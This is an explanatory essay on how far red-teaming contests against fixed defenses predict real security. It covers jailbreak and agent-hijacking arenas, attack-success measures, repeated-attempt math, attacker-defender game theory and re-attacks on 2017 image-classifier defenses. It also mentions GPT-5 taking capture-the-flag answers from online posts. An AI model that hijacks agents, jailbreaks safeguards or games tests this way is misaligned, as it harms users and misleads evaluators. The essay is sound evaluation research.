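# What attacks on fixed defenses predict: jailbreak arenas, capture-the-flag contests and adversarial machine-learning challenges

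## What a contest against a fixed defense measures

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. Much of the public evidence about the security of artificial intelligence, especially the large language models behind chatbots and automated assistants, comes from red-teaming contests. An organizer provides one or more systems, offers prizes, lets outsiders attack for a few weeks and publishes how often they succeeded. In most of these contests, the defense stays the same throughout. Outside them, developers patch, retrain and close accounts, and attackers look for another way in. How well a contest score applies to those changing conditions depends first on what the organizer counted.

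### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse, such as writing instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a class of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

An indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. An agent is a model that reads mail, browses, edits code or makes payments on somebody's behalf. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents generally take in their developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as a single input without clearly separating them, which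 is an old weakness in computer security.

Adversarial examples came earlier than jailbreaks. They are inputs, typically images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe these attacks as easier to evaluate than attacks on language models. The attacker could change each pixel only by a fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the label was wrong, which a program can check. A language model writes free text, so deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

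Capture-the-flag contests avoid the judging problem. The organizer hides a secret string, the flag, inside a system, and a player wins by submitting it. In AI versions, the organizer puts a secret in a model's instructions and invites people to extract it. The format is also used to test AI models as attackers, but a model can submit the correct flag while using little of the skill the puzzle is supposed to test. CAISI found three instances on Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the answer from material that other people had posted online.

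### How a contest runs

Gray Swan, a company with a public attack platform, held its AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the rules, which are typical. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a precise definition of a violation. Participants attacked anonymous agents built on 22 models, saw each reply immediately, revised their attack and tried again. An automated judge scored the results, and experts from government AI institutes could hear appeals. The organizers added new scenarios each week, but the contest had no step in which defenders responded to what the attackers had found. A defense that does not change while people attack it is called a frozen defender.

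Freezing the defense keeps the target the same for every attempt. If the organizer patched a model halfway through, a single success rate for all attempts would describe neither version. Rando and colleagues complain of this problem with commercial models, which developers update without notice, so researchers cannot be sure which version they tested.

A contest can be repeated and still test a fixed defense each time. Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), its organizers, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describe plans to use new scenarios and the latest models in every edition, so each edition tests different targets. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge built around a simulated email assistant,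 the organizers instead strengthened the defenses after the first phase and then let the attackers try again.

### Three forecasts from one score

Suppose attackers in a contest get through on 2% of their attempts. The most modest prediction from this result is that replaying the recorded attacks, meaning running them again unchanged, will work on the same system. Even that prediction can fail, because language models usually generate text partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the models they had beaten, the attacks did not always work again.

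Another reader concludes that new attackers will succeed on the same system. This reader is treating the contestants as a sample of attackers, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely later attackers match them in skill, time spent and knowledge of the target.

Developers and regulators usually want to know whether attackers will succeed after the defense has changed and the attackers have responded. A contest against a fixed defense can't show this, because the defense doesn't change during the contest and attackers have no change to respond to. CAISI's experience with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much this can matter. The upgraded model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, so replaying those attacks alone made the upgrade look like a fix. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the upgraded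 model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old attack.

A successful attack proves that a defense has a flaw. Failure to break it is much weaker evidence that it is secure, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued long before language models. His essay *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) recalls FEAL, an encryption algorithm whose designers offered a prize in the mid-1980s to anyone who could recover a message from its encrypted form. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly, and everyone agrees that it was badly flawed.

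### The measures and what each one hides

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could try attacks on an agent in unjudged chats and submit only the promising ones, so the same 8,648 successes come to 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. Many academic papers instead use "ASR" for the share of *goals* that an attacker reached at least once, which is usually much larger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request, while another scored 31% with one try.

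The team success rate (TSR) is the share of teams attempting a target that eventually break it. Unlike per-attempt counting, it does not give excess weight to a participant who sends thousands of near-copies. However, it ignores effort, so a team that got through on its third message counts the same as one that needed three weeks. Teams also choose their targets, so the rate for a hard target excludes any strong team that skipped it.

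The number of attempts before the first success comes closer to measuring the effort an attack takes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) computes it from stored attempts. If M attempts on a goal include s successes, the first success falls on average at position (M + 1)/(s + 1) in a random order. With 100 attempts and four successes, that is about the twentieth attempt. The paper reports the median over goals with at least one success, because a goal that nobody reached has no first success to count. If a developer blocks every attack on the harder goals, those goals drop out of the median and the easier ones remain, so the improved defense appears to fall sooner than the old one.

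The share of goals broken at least once suits a defender who cannot tolerate a single failure of a given kind, but it cannot rank models once attackers have broken every goal on all of them. This happened in the 2025 agent challenge, where all 22 models failed on every target behavior at least once, although their per-attempt failure rates differed considerably.

Success within k attempts, often written ASR@k, is the share of goals an attacker achieves within that limit. It is probably the most useful of the five measures, provided every attacker gets the same k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. On one model, a method that rewords requests beat one based on nested fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. When they limited both to at most five responses per goal, which also meant cutting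 the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, the rewording method lost by 50 points.

All five measures inherit the errors of whoever decides what a success is. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate a request into a little-used language. A checker that merely looked for refusal phrases passed 96% of goals; a language model with a proper scoring guide passed 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes on one model had simply translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation: if the true success rate is α, a judge will on average report

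TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The second term matters most when attacks rarely work. Take a true rate of 0.5% and a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 1% of failures, which sounds respectable. The reported rate is 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the counted successes are mistakes.

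### Effort, prizes, feedback and access

Contest scores also depend on conditions unrelated to the defense, most obviously the amount of effort attackers put in. More effort can only raise the share of goals broken and the number of teams that succeed. It can raise or lower the success rate per attempt, because beginners' failures lower the rate while reusing a working template across goals raises it. Organizers rarely control these factors. Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours amount to 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. In Gray Swan's arena, participants switched freely among targets, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

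Prize rules affect which attacks the organizer collects. The 2025 agent challenge divided $171,800 among prizes for total breaks, quantity, speed and first breaks. Paying for each break raises the ASR by encouraging people to reuse a working method wherever it fits, while paying for first breaks raises coverage by encouraging them to try goals that nobody has reached. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. This rewards people for trimming an attack that already works, and every trimmed version can add a success without revealing a new weakness. The size of the prize also matters, because at Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour for a competent analyst, $10,000 paid for two weeks of work, and only from somebody willing to risk getting nothing.

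Feedback mainly helps contestants reach a first success sooner. A contestant who sees the agent's reply can tell whether an attempt nearly worked and adjust it, whereas somebody who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what the agents that read it did. Organizers run contests largely because contestants can respond to the defense in this way. Static attacks, which are written in advance without feedback from the defense, become less effective as developers train against them, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests because real adversaries tailor their techniques to the target. Attacks designed or revised to beat a particular defense are called adaptive attacks, and a contest with live feedback collects them even when the defense itself never changes.

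Knowing the details of a defense raises attack success rates. The LLMail-Inject participants knew which defenses they faced. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves. That claim is slightly too strong, because the rates show only what those participants achieved in those weeks, and a more patient group with the same access could do better. Withholding details lowers success rates, which is how FEAL survived its contest.

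### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A rate of half a percent per attempt looks like safety until one asks how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, all of the first 100 fail with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61, so the attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 99%. It first exceeds 50% at the 139th attempt, and the first success takes 200 attempts on average.

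Repetition works in practice, even without skill. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. By their stricter judge, none of the requests succeeded with one response each, and 25 succeeded with 100 responses each.

The formula is correct for a single goal with a constant p. People usually apply it to an average over many goals, which makes the estimate too high whenever the goals differ in difficulty. Imagine 100 goals, of which one is reached in half of all attempts and the other 99 are never reached. The average success rate is 0.5%. The formula then predicts that 99% of the goals will be reached within 1,000 attempts each, but the true figure is 1%. Real systems are less extreme, but averaging the rates first never gives too low an answer, because each further attempt at a goal adds less than the one before.

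In published tests, repeated attempts raise success rates less than they would if each attempt were independent. CAISI ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at the average rate would have raised it to nearly 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives benchmark figures for a later model, which fall further below the rate expected from independent attempts as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic published newer figures with the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, including tests that gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario.

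| System and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per goal | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | about 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
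| Claude Opus 5, computer use (Anthropic) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

In the last two rows, the per-attempt rates are nearly identical, yet attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario, which accounted for all of the computer-use successes (about 15 in 2,800 attempts). The tests differ in other ways too. For coding, the attacker had trained against earlier models, and for computer use it trained directly on the test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the newer model as similar or better on every prompt-injection test it reports.

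In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests to confirm that each request on its own follows the formula. The average success rate across requests rises more slowly than the pooled formula predicts. Its negative logarithm shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, roughly a·k^(−b), because of a tail of very resistant requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean, which affects how to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to ten thousand, but the pooled formula is wrong either way.

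Attempts on the same goal can also be too similar. If a system always gives the same reply to the same input, repeating an attempt adds nothing, and slight variations on a failed idea may add little. *Depth, Not Breadth* says a figure for N attempts is valid only if the attempts really differ, through randomness in either the attack or the target, and it suggests counting the distinct responses as a simple check. Near-duplicates, like uneven goals, make the formula predict too many successes.

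Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each refusal has a higher p on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. A calculation from the early rate will therefore be too low. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from people who had studied their target, so it can't be modeled as independent repetitions of the old attack. Learning can easily outweigh the other corrections when a skilled attacker concentrates on one goal, but the uneven difficulty of the goals probably matters more when an automated attacker spreads a fixed set of attacks over many of them.

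All of these corrections keep the original formula's assumption that attempt 1,000 meets the same system as attempt 1. That assumption always holds in a contest with a fixed defense. In real use, Anthropic notes, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. A defender who detects one attempt can change the system before the next.

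## Theory: why the order of moves matters

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it can describe exactly what a contest with a fixed defense leaves out. Let L(d, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defense d. In a contest, the organizer fixes d and the contestants vary a. After the contest, the developer can change d too, and the result depends on which side has seen the other's latest choice.

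### A ranking that reverses twice

Suppose there are two defenses, X and Y, and two attacks, A and B. Attack A is widely known, while attack B is tailored and takes more skill. The attack success rates below are invented, and lower rates are better for the defender.

| Defense | Attack A | Attack B | Score if 90% of entrants use A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 90% | 13.5% | 90% |
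| Y | 20% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| X after a patch | 25% | 15% | 24% | 25% |

If each entrant makes one attempt, attacks succeed against X 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5% of the time and against Y 21% of the time, so X wins. Then other attackers learn B and break X 90% of the time and Y only 30%. X's developer responds with a patch that stops most B attacks but lets more A attacks through. Attackers go back to A, which now works against X 25% of the time, and X leads again.

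Because its numbers are invented, the example shows only that such reversals are possible. Contests that update their defenses between rounds could measure how often they happen. But the example does not depend on unusual conditions. If a share q of the entrants uses B, X scores 5 + 85q percent and Y scores 20 + 10q percent, and the two are equal at q = 0.2. The winner therefore depends on the entrants, specifically on whether more than a fifth of them know the tailored attack.

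Of the three, the patched version of X performs best in the worst case but has the poorest contest score. Rerunning the contest with the same participants would therefore make the patch look like a mistake.

### What a contest estimates and what it bounds

The contest score is the average over the attackers who took part, Σ q(a)·L(d, a), where q(a) is the share of attempts that use attack a. A contest estimates this average directly, and with thousands of attempts the estimate can be precise.

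The worst case for the frozen defense, max over a of L(d, a), is harder to estimate. The best attack anyone found gives only a lower bound. In the example, the entrants who used B were a tenth of the field but produced two thirds of the successes against X (9 of the 13.5 percentage points). An organizer who reported success by type of attack would have seen the danger. Failed attacks don't provide an upper bound on the worst case. If one attack fails in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but that limit doesn't apply to other attacks. If nobody had thought of B, X would have scored 5% and the results wouldn't have shown its weakness to B.

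Once both sides can choose, the order matters. A defender who has to choose first, knowing that attackers will see the choice, picks the defense with the lowest worst case:

min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

If the attackers commit first, the result is max over a of min over d of L(d, a). This is never higher than when the defender commits first, because a defender who has seen the attack can do at least as well as one who hasn't. If the available defenses are Y and the patched X, a defender who moves first chooses X and loses 25% of the time. A defender who moves second uses Y against A and X against B, so the attackers' best choice is A, which works 20% of the time.

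When the sides move at the same time, the defender should randomize. Choosing between the two defenses by coin toss on each attempt gives 22.5% against both A (the average of 25% and 20%) and B (the average of 15% and 30%). *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a similar result for adversarial examples: for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one has a better worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that when both sides randomize, it makes no difference who moves first. But finding the right mixture requires describing everything the attacker could do, which is much easier for small changes to an image than for free text.

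A contest does not bound any of these game values. The worst case for the frozen defense is an upper bound on what a defender who moves first must accept, because the defender can always keep that defense. But the contest gives only a lower bound on that worst case, and the value of the game may be above or below that lower bound. A patched defense adds a new row to the table, and the contest has not tested any attacks against it.

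### Spam filters that expect an answer

Researchers first worked through these problems on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a spammer and a filter that adds up the evidence from individual words. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that get an email past the filter, and makes no changes if they would cost more than a delivered email is worth. The filter's owner then works out which innocent-looking emails are probably disguised spam.

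The experiment used 2,893 emails, of which 481 were spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails when the spammer did nothing. When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each email, it missed all 481. A filter prepared for this attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Preparation helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails, and the prepared one still missed 164. Testing the ordinary filter only on the original spam would have shown 94 misses, whether the spammer later added words, replaced them or did nothing.

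Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides continue for many rounds. In the word-adding game they never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped those words, and the filter came to count them as signs of legitimate email again. The X and Y example can cycle in the same way: attackers answer the patched X with A (25% success), the defender switches to Y (20%), attackers switch to B (30%), and the defender returns to the patched X (15%). The success rate a contest records would depend on when in this cycle it took place.

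The spam game assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. For language models, the assumption about the developer's knowledge is the bigger problem. The prepared filter did well because its owner knew that the spammer could only add words, whereas a developer who patches a chatbot doesn't know what attackers will try next.

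*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) starts from the order of moves. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it before choosing. Here the leader is the owner of an email filter and the follower is the sender. The owner predicts which email would suit the sender best under each possible filter, then chooses the filter that does best on the email predicted for it.

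This differs from preparing for the worst. A spammer wants to sell something, and harming the email provider is a side effect, so designing a filter against pure malice can be too pessimistic. The approach also differs from finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side could improve on alone. The Nash solution applies here only if the sender knows nothing about the filter in advance, but a sender who can test messages against it knows something.

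Brückner and Scheffer trained seven kinds of filter on old email and tested them on later email, over periods of up to several years. Their best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 statistically significant comparisons and lost in 5. It beat the version that assumed purely malicious senders 48 to 9, but the Nash filter only 16 to 14. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from expecting senders to respond at all, and little from getting the order of moves right. The senders of the later spam had never encountered these filters, so their spam was not a response to them.

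The method assumes that the follower, here the attacker, minimizes a cost function that the defender can write down. This assumption is the most likely to fail outside spam, because many jailbreakers work for fun, status or a prize. The game also ends after the attacker responds once, whereas a developer can patch again.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the leader-follower model to the turns of a single conversation. The chatbot commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. A reply that declines a request but offers a safer tip avoids an immediate failure, yet it may help the attacker on the next turn. A contest with live feedback captures this exchange but not the slower one in which the developer reads the conversations and changes the chatbot.

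### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists had met the same difficulty in forecasting the effects of government policy. They fitted statistical models to past data, inserted a new policy and read off the predicted result. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this method cannot work in general, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The fitted numbers summarize decisions that people made while expecting the old policy. When the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the numbers.

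One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard estimate of its effect treated the credit as permanent. Lucas supposed that companies know it comes and goes, with about one year on and five years off. They then hurry to buy while it lasts, and switching it on raises the desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. The standard estimate can be wrong even if its data are good, because it assumes companies will behave as they would under a different policy.

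In a security contest, the 90-to-10 split between A and B is a number of this kind. It describes what people did while X was in its original form, and it may not hold after X is patched. Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts are often accurate despite his critique, because people usually adapt slowly. By the same reasoning, a contest score can be a fair forecast for the first weeks after the contest, if the defense stays the same and similar people attack it.

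He also argued that people's responses become predictable when the government follows a stable rule that everyone understands. A security test could apply this idea by evaluating a *patching rule*, such as adding every successful attack to a filter within a day, against attackers who know the rule. The assumption that everyone understands the rule is the most likely to fail, because developers seldom explain how they patch. A newly invented jailbreak also can't be predicted from any rule they announce.

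*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) adds the feedback to machine-learning theory. It replaces the usual fixed source of data with D(θ), the data that appear after somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. In security, θ is the defense and D(θ) is the mix of attacks that follows. The goal is to minimize the *performative risk*, the average loss of θ on D(θ).

In a later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split this risk into two parts. If φ is the old model and θ the new one, then

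risk of θ on D(θ) = risk of θ on D(φ) + (risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)).

The first term is the new model's loss on the old data. In security, a developer measures it by replaying recorded attacks against a patched system. The bracket is the effect of the attackers' response, which replay cannot measure. In the example, attackers had all moved to B before the patch, so replay on the patched X gives 15%. They then switch to A, which adds 10 points. CAISI's tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the same gap in practice, although they compare the strongest old and new attacks rather than the averages.

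Perdomo and colleagues then showed that, under certain conditions, a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will converge to a stable model. Let ε measure how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of what it was.

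If the factor exceeds one, retraining may never settle. In a small example from the paper, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when the prediction is above one half and 1 when it is below. With retraining, the prediction jumps between 0 and 1 and never reaches the best value, one half.

A stable model does at least as well as any other model would on the data it attracts, but it is not necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the incoming data gives no reason to change it, even when a quite different model would have a lower risk once deployed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can accurately forecast the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk of any model in the comparison. A developer could therefore predict a defense's break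 rate correctly every month even though a different defense would work better.

For attackers, the weakest assumption in this theory is that D(θ) has no memory, meaning that deploying the same model twice draws the same data. Attackers keep and share what they learn, so a developer who returned to last year's defense would face better attacks than last year. The convergence result also requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. But an attacker who always picks the best available attack can switch entirely from attack A to attack B after a small patch makes A slightly worse than B.

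### Adding the failures to the test

A developer might try to avoid these problems by renewing the test. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for inputs that the current model gets wrong, organizers add these to the data, and developers train the next model on the result. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyzed how much this can achieve under three generous assumptions: every training run gets the error on its own data down to ε, people find all the errors of the current model, and a perfect solution exists.

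The first rounds reduce error a lot. After round one, the first model's errors make up half of the new data. The second model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of that data, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. Since the first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all cases, both are wrong together on at most 2ε². A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and adding up the bounds for the three pairs gives an error of at most 11ε², which is 0.11% if ε is 1%.

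Further rounds come with no such guarantee. For any number of rounds, and however the organizers weight the data, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error stays at or above ε²/8. The error persists because later models can get examples wrong that earlier ones got right and still meet the target for overall error. Such cases might be rare, so they also ran simulations on two standard datasets, one of images and one of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero in both, although a perfect classifier was possible. A nested design with nine rounds of searching brings the error down to the order of ε³, but it is much harder to organize.

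Wrong labels make things worse because no model can learn cases that people labeled at random. Even if these cases start as a small share of the total, they keep turning up as failures and come to fill a large part of the data. Contests over harmful text face the same risk, since judges often disagree about what counts as a success. A developer who trains on every disputed success may spend most of the effort on the judges' mistakes.

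Shirali and colleagues measure success as the average error over a fixed collection of cases, which is where their theory fits security worst. An error rate of 0.11% is excellent for sorting photographs but gives little protection against an attacker who can find an input in that 0.11% and send it every time. Red-teamers also find only some of the failures, so experiments with repeated red-blue rounds are needed to show whether real attackers and defenders can get the error even that low.

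### When a fixed test is enough

Arguably, this theory is irrelevant to many systems. If a weakness comes from the basic design, patches will not remove it, and the developer learns what matters from a contest that exposes it. If patches are slow or expensive, the system in use is fixed most of the time, as it is in a contest.

The first argument is correct if one attack succeeds at least 20% of the time against *every* defense the developer could deploy. In that case, no order of moves brings the attackers below 20%. Attack A meets this condition if the developer can choose only Y or the patched X. But if the developer can also choose the original X, against which A succeeds only 5% of the time, then moving second lets the developer hold the attackers to 15%. Calling a weakness structural is therefore a claim about every possible defense, and a contest tests only a few of them.

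There is good reason to believe such a claim about prompt injection, because current agents mix instructions with outside data and failed uniformly in the 2025 agent challenge. It would be surprising if a patched model of the same design never failed. That supports forecasting that somebody will break the next version, but not how often or which model will do best. Developers can also add defenses outside the design, such as a separate program that blocks every payment until a person approves it, which adds a new row to the table whatever the model does.

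The argument from slow patching has better support in theory. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that adapts more slowly is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, and the filter's owner is the leader. If the owner retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to choose emails that will get past the next filter, and they become the leaders. The result assumes that one side is much faster than the other and that both learn steadily from experience.

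When patching is slow, the worst case against the frozen defense matters most, but the usual contest score is an average. The example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose attackers take one week to find the best attack on any new version and make the same number of attempts every week for half a year. In the first week they use the contest's mix of A and B, and in the first week after a patch they still use B.

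| When X gets its patch | Average success against X over 26 weeks | Against Y, never patched |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks | 26.7% | 29.7% |
| After 3 weeks | 29.2% | 29.7% |
| After 4 weeks | 31.7% | 29.7% |
| Never | 87.1% | 29.7% |

X is the better choice if its developer can patch within three weeks, and Y is better if the patch takes four. The contest score of 13.5% is too low in every row. A fixed test is enough for a system that nobody will patch, such as a model that users have already downloaded, but only if the testers have the time and knowledge to find B.

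A contest can also make a system look weaker than it will be in use, if the developer updates faster than attackers adapt. The developer then moves second, which in the example lowers the attackers' best result from 25% to 20%. Many AI services update at both speeds, because a developer can change a filter around the model in hours, while retraining the model takes much longer. Attackers may then move first against the filter and second against the model, and a single contest score for the whole system does not separate the two.

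## Image and malware classifier contests: what became of the winners

Image classifiers have the longest record of follow-up. A trained classifier is a file that doesn't change, so researchers can attack a contest winner again years later, with more knowledge or better methods, and compare the new score directly with the original.

### The 2017 contest

Google Brain organized a competition for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Contestants submitted programs in three tracks. One track was for classifiers built to resist attack. The other two were for attack programs, which had to cause any wrong label in one track and a particular wrong label in the other. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and then ran every defense on the altered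 images. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, with the limit drawn at random for each batch of 100 images.

The attackers did not know which defenses they would face and could not send them test images. They relied on transfer, meaning that an image that fools several of the attacker's own classifiers often fools unfamiliar ones too. Three optional development rounds in August and September let both sides revise their programs, but neither side could respond to the other during the final round.

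A defense's score was the share of altered images it labeled correctly, averaged over all attacks. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also scored each of the 107 defenses against only the attack that fooled it most often.

| Place | Defense | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
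| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organizers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

One attack made TSAIL's winning classifier mislabel 88% of the images. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted toward the score, so this one lowered TSAIL's average by only about 0.6 percentage points. If entries had been ranked by their worst result, the one in 24th place would have won. The invented defense X in the game-theory example also had a high average and a poor worst case, but here the organizers could see the pattern in their own data before anybody ran a follow-up.

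### Re-attacking the winner

TSAIL's defense was a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before the classifier sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, explain that training a denoiser to restore the original pixels worked badly because the small errors it left grew through the classifier's layers. They instead trained theirs to restore the classifier's internal response. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, attacks limited to 4/255 cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. The denoiser raised it to 75.2%, almost as high as on unaltered images.

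Liao and colleagues called these attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the target. But the attacker in their test had access only to the classifier and did not know about the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker the denoiser as well. They treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran an unmodified standard attack on it. At the same limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the network give every image a randomly chosen wrong label.

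Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, got the same result with even smaller changes, reducing the denoiser's accuracy from 75% to 0% at 2/255. They also attacked the method behind the second-place entry, which resizes and pads each image at random, and reduced its accuracy from 36% to about 1%. These results don't fully establish how the entries themselves would have fared. The second-place team had added random resizing to a classifier that already had some resistance, but Uesato and colleagues tested the resizing alone. TSAIL had averaged four defended classifiers, and Athalye and Carlini don't say whether they attacked all four.

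Liao and colleagues argued that resistance to outsiders matters more than resistance to attackers with full access, because attackers of real systems seldom have such access. Athalye and Carlini answered that even an outsider may know that a defense is in place and lack only its exact parameters. The contest score reasonably predicted how the defense would perform against attackers who knew nothing about it. The score stopped applying to the public version once TSAIL released its code and trained models, because anyone could then have full access. The organizers of a later contest changed the rules accordingly. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* describes a format in which attackers could query each model and both sides kept revising their work.

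### How a defense can hide its gradient

The denoiser was easy to break because it was smooth, and nobody had yet attacked it directly. Other defenses are harder to break because they interfere with the attack method.

In the usual attack on an image classifier, the attacker calculates the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats the process perhaps a hundred times. If the calculated gradient is zero or misleading, the attack fails, even when an image well within the limit would fool the classifier.

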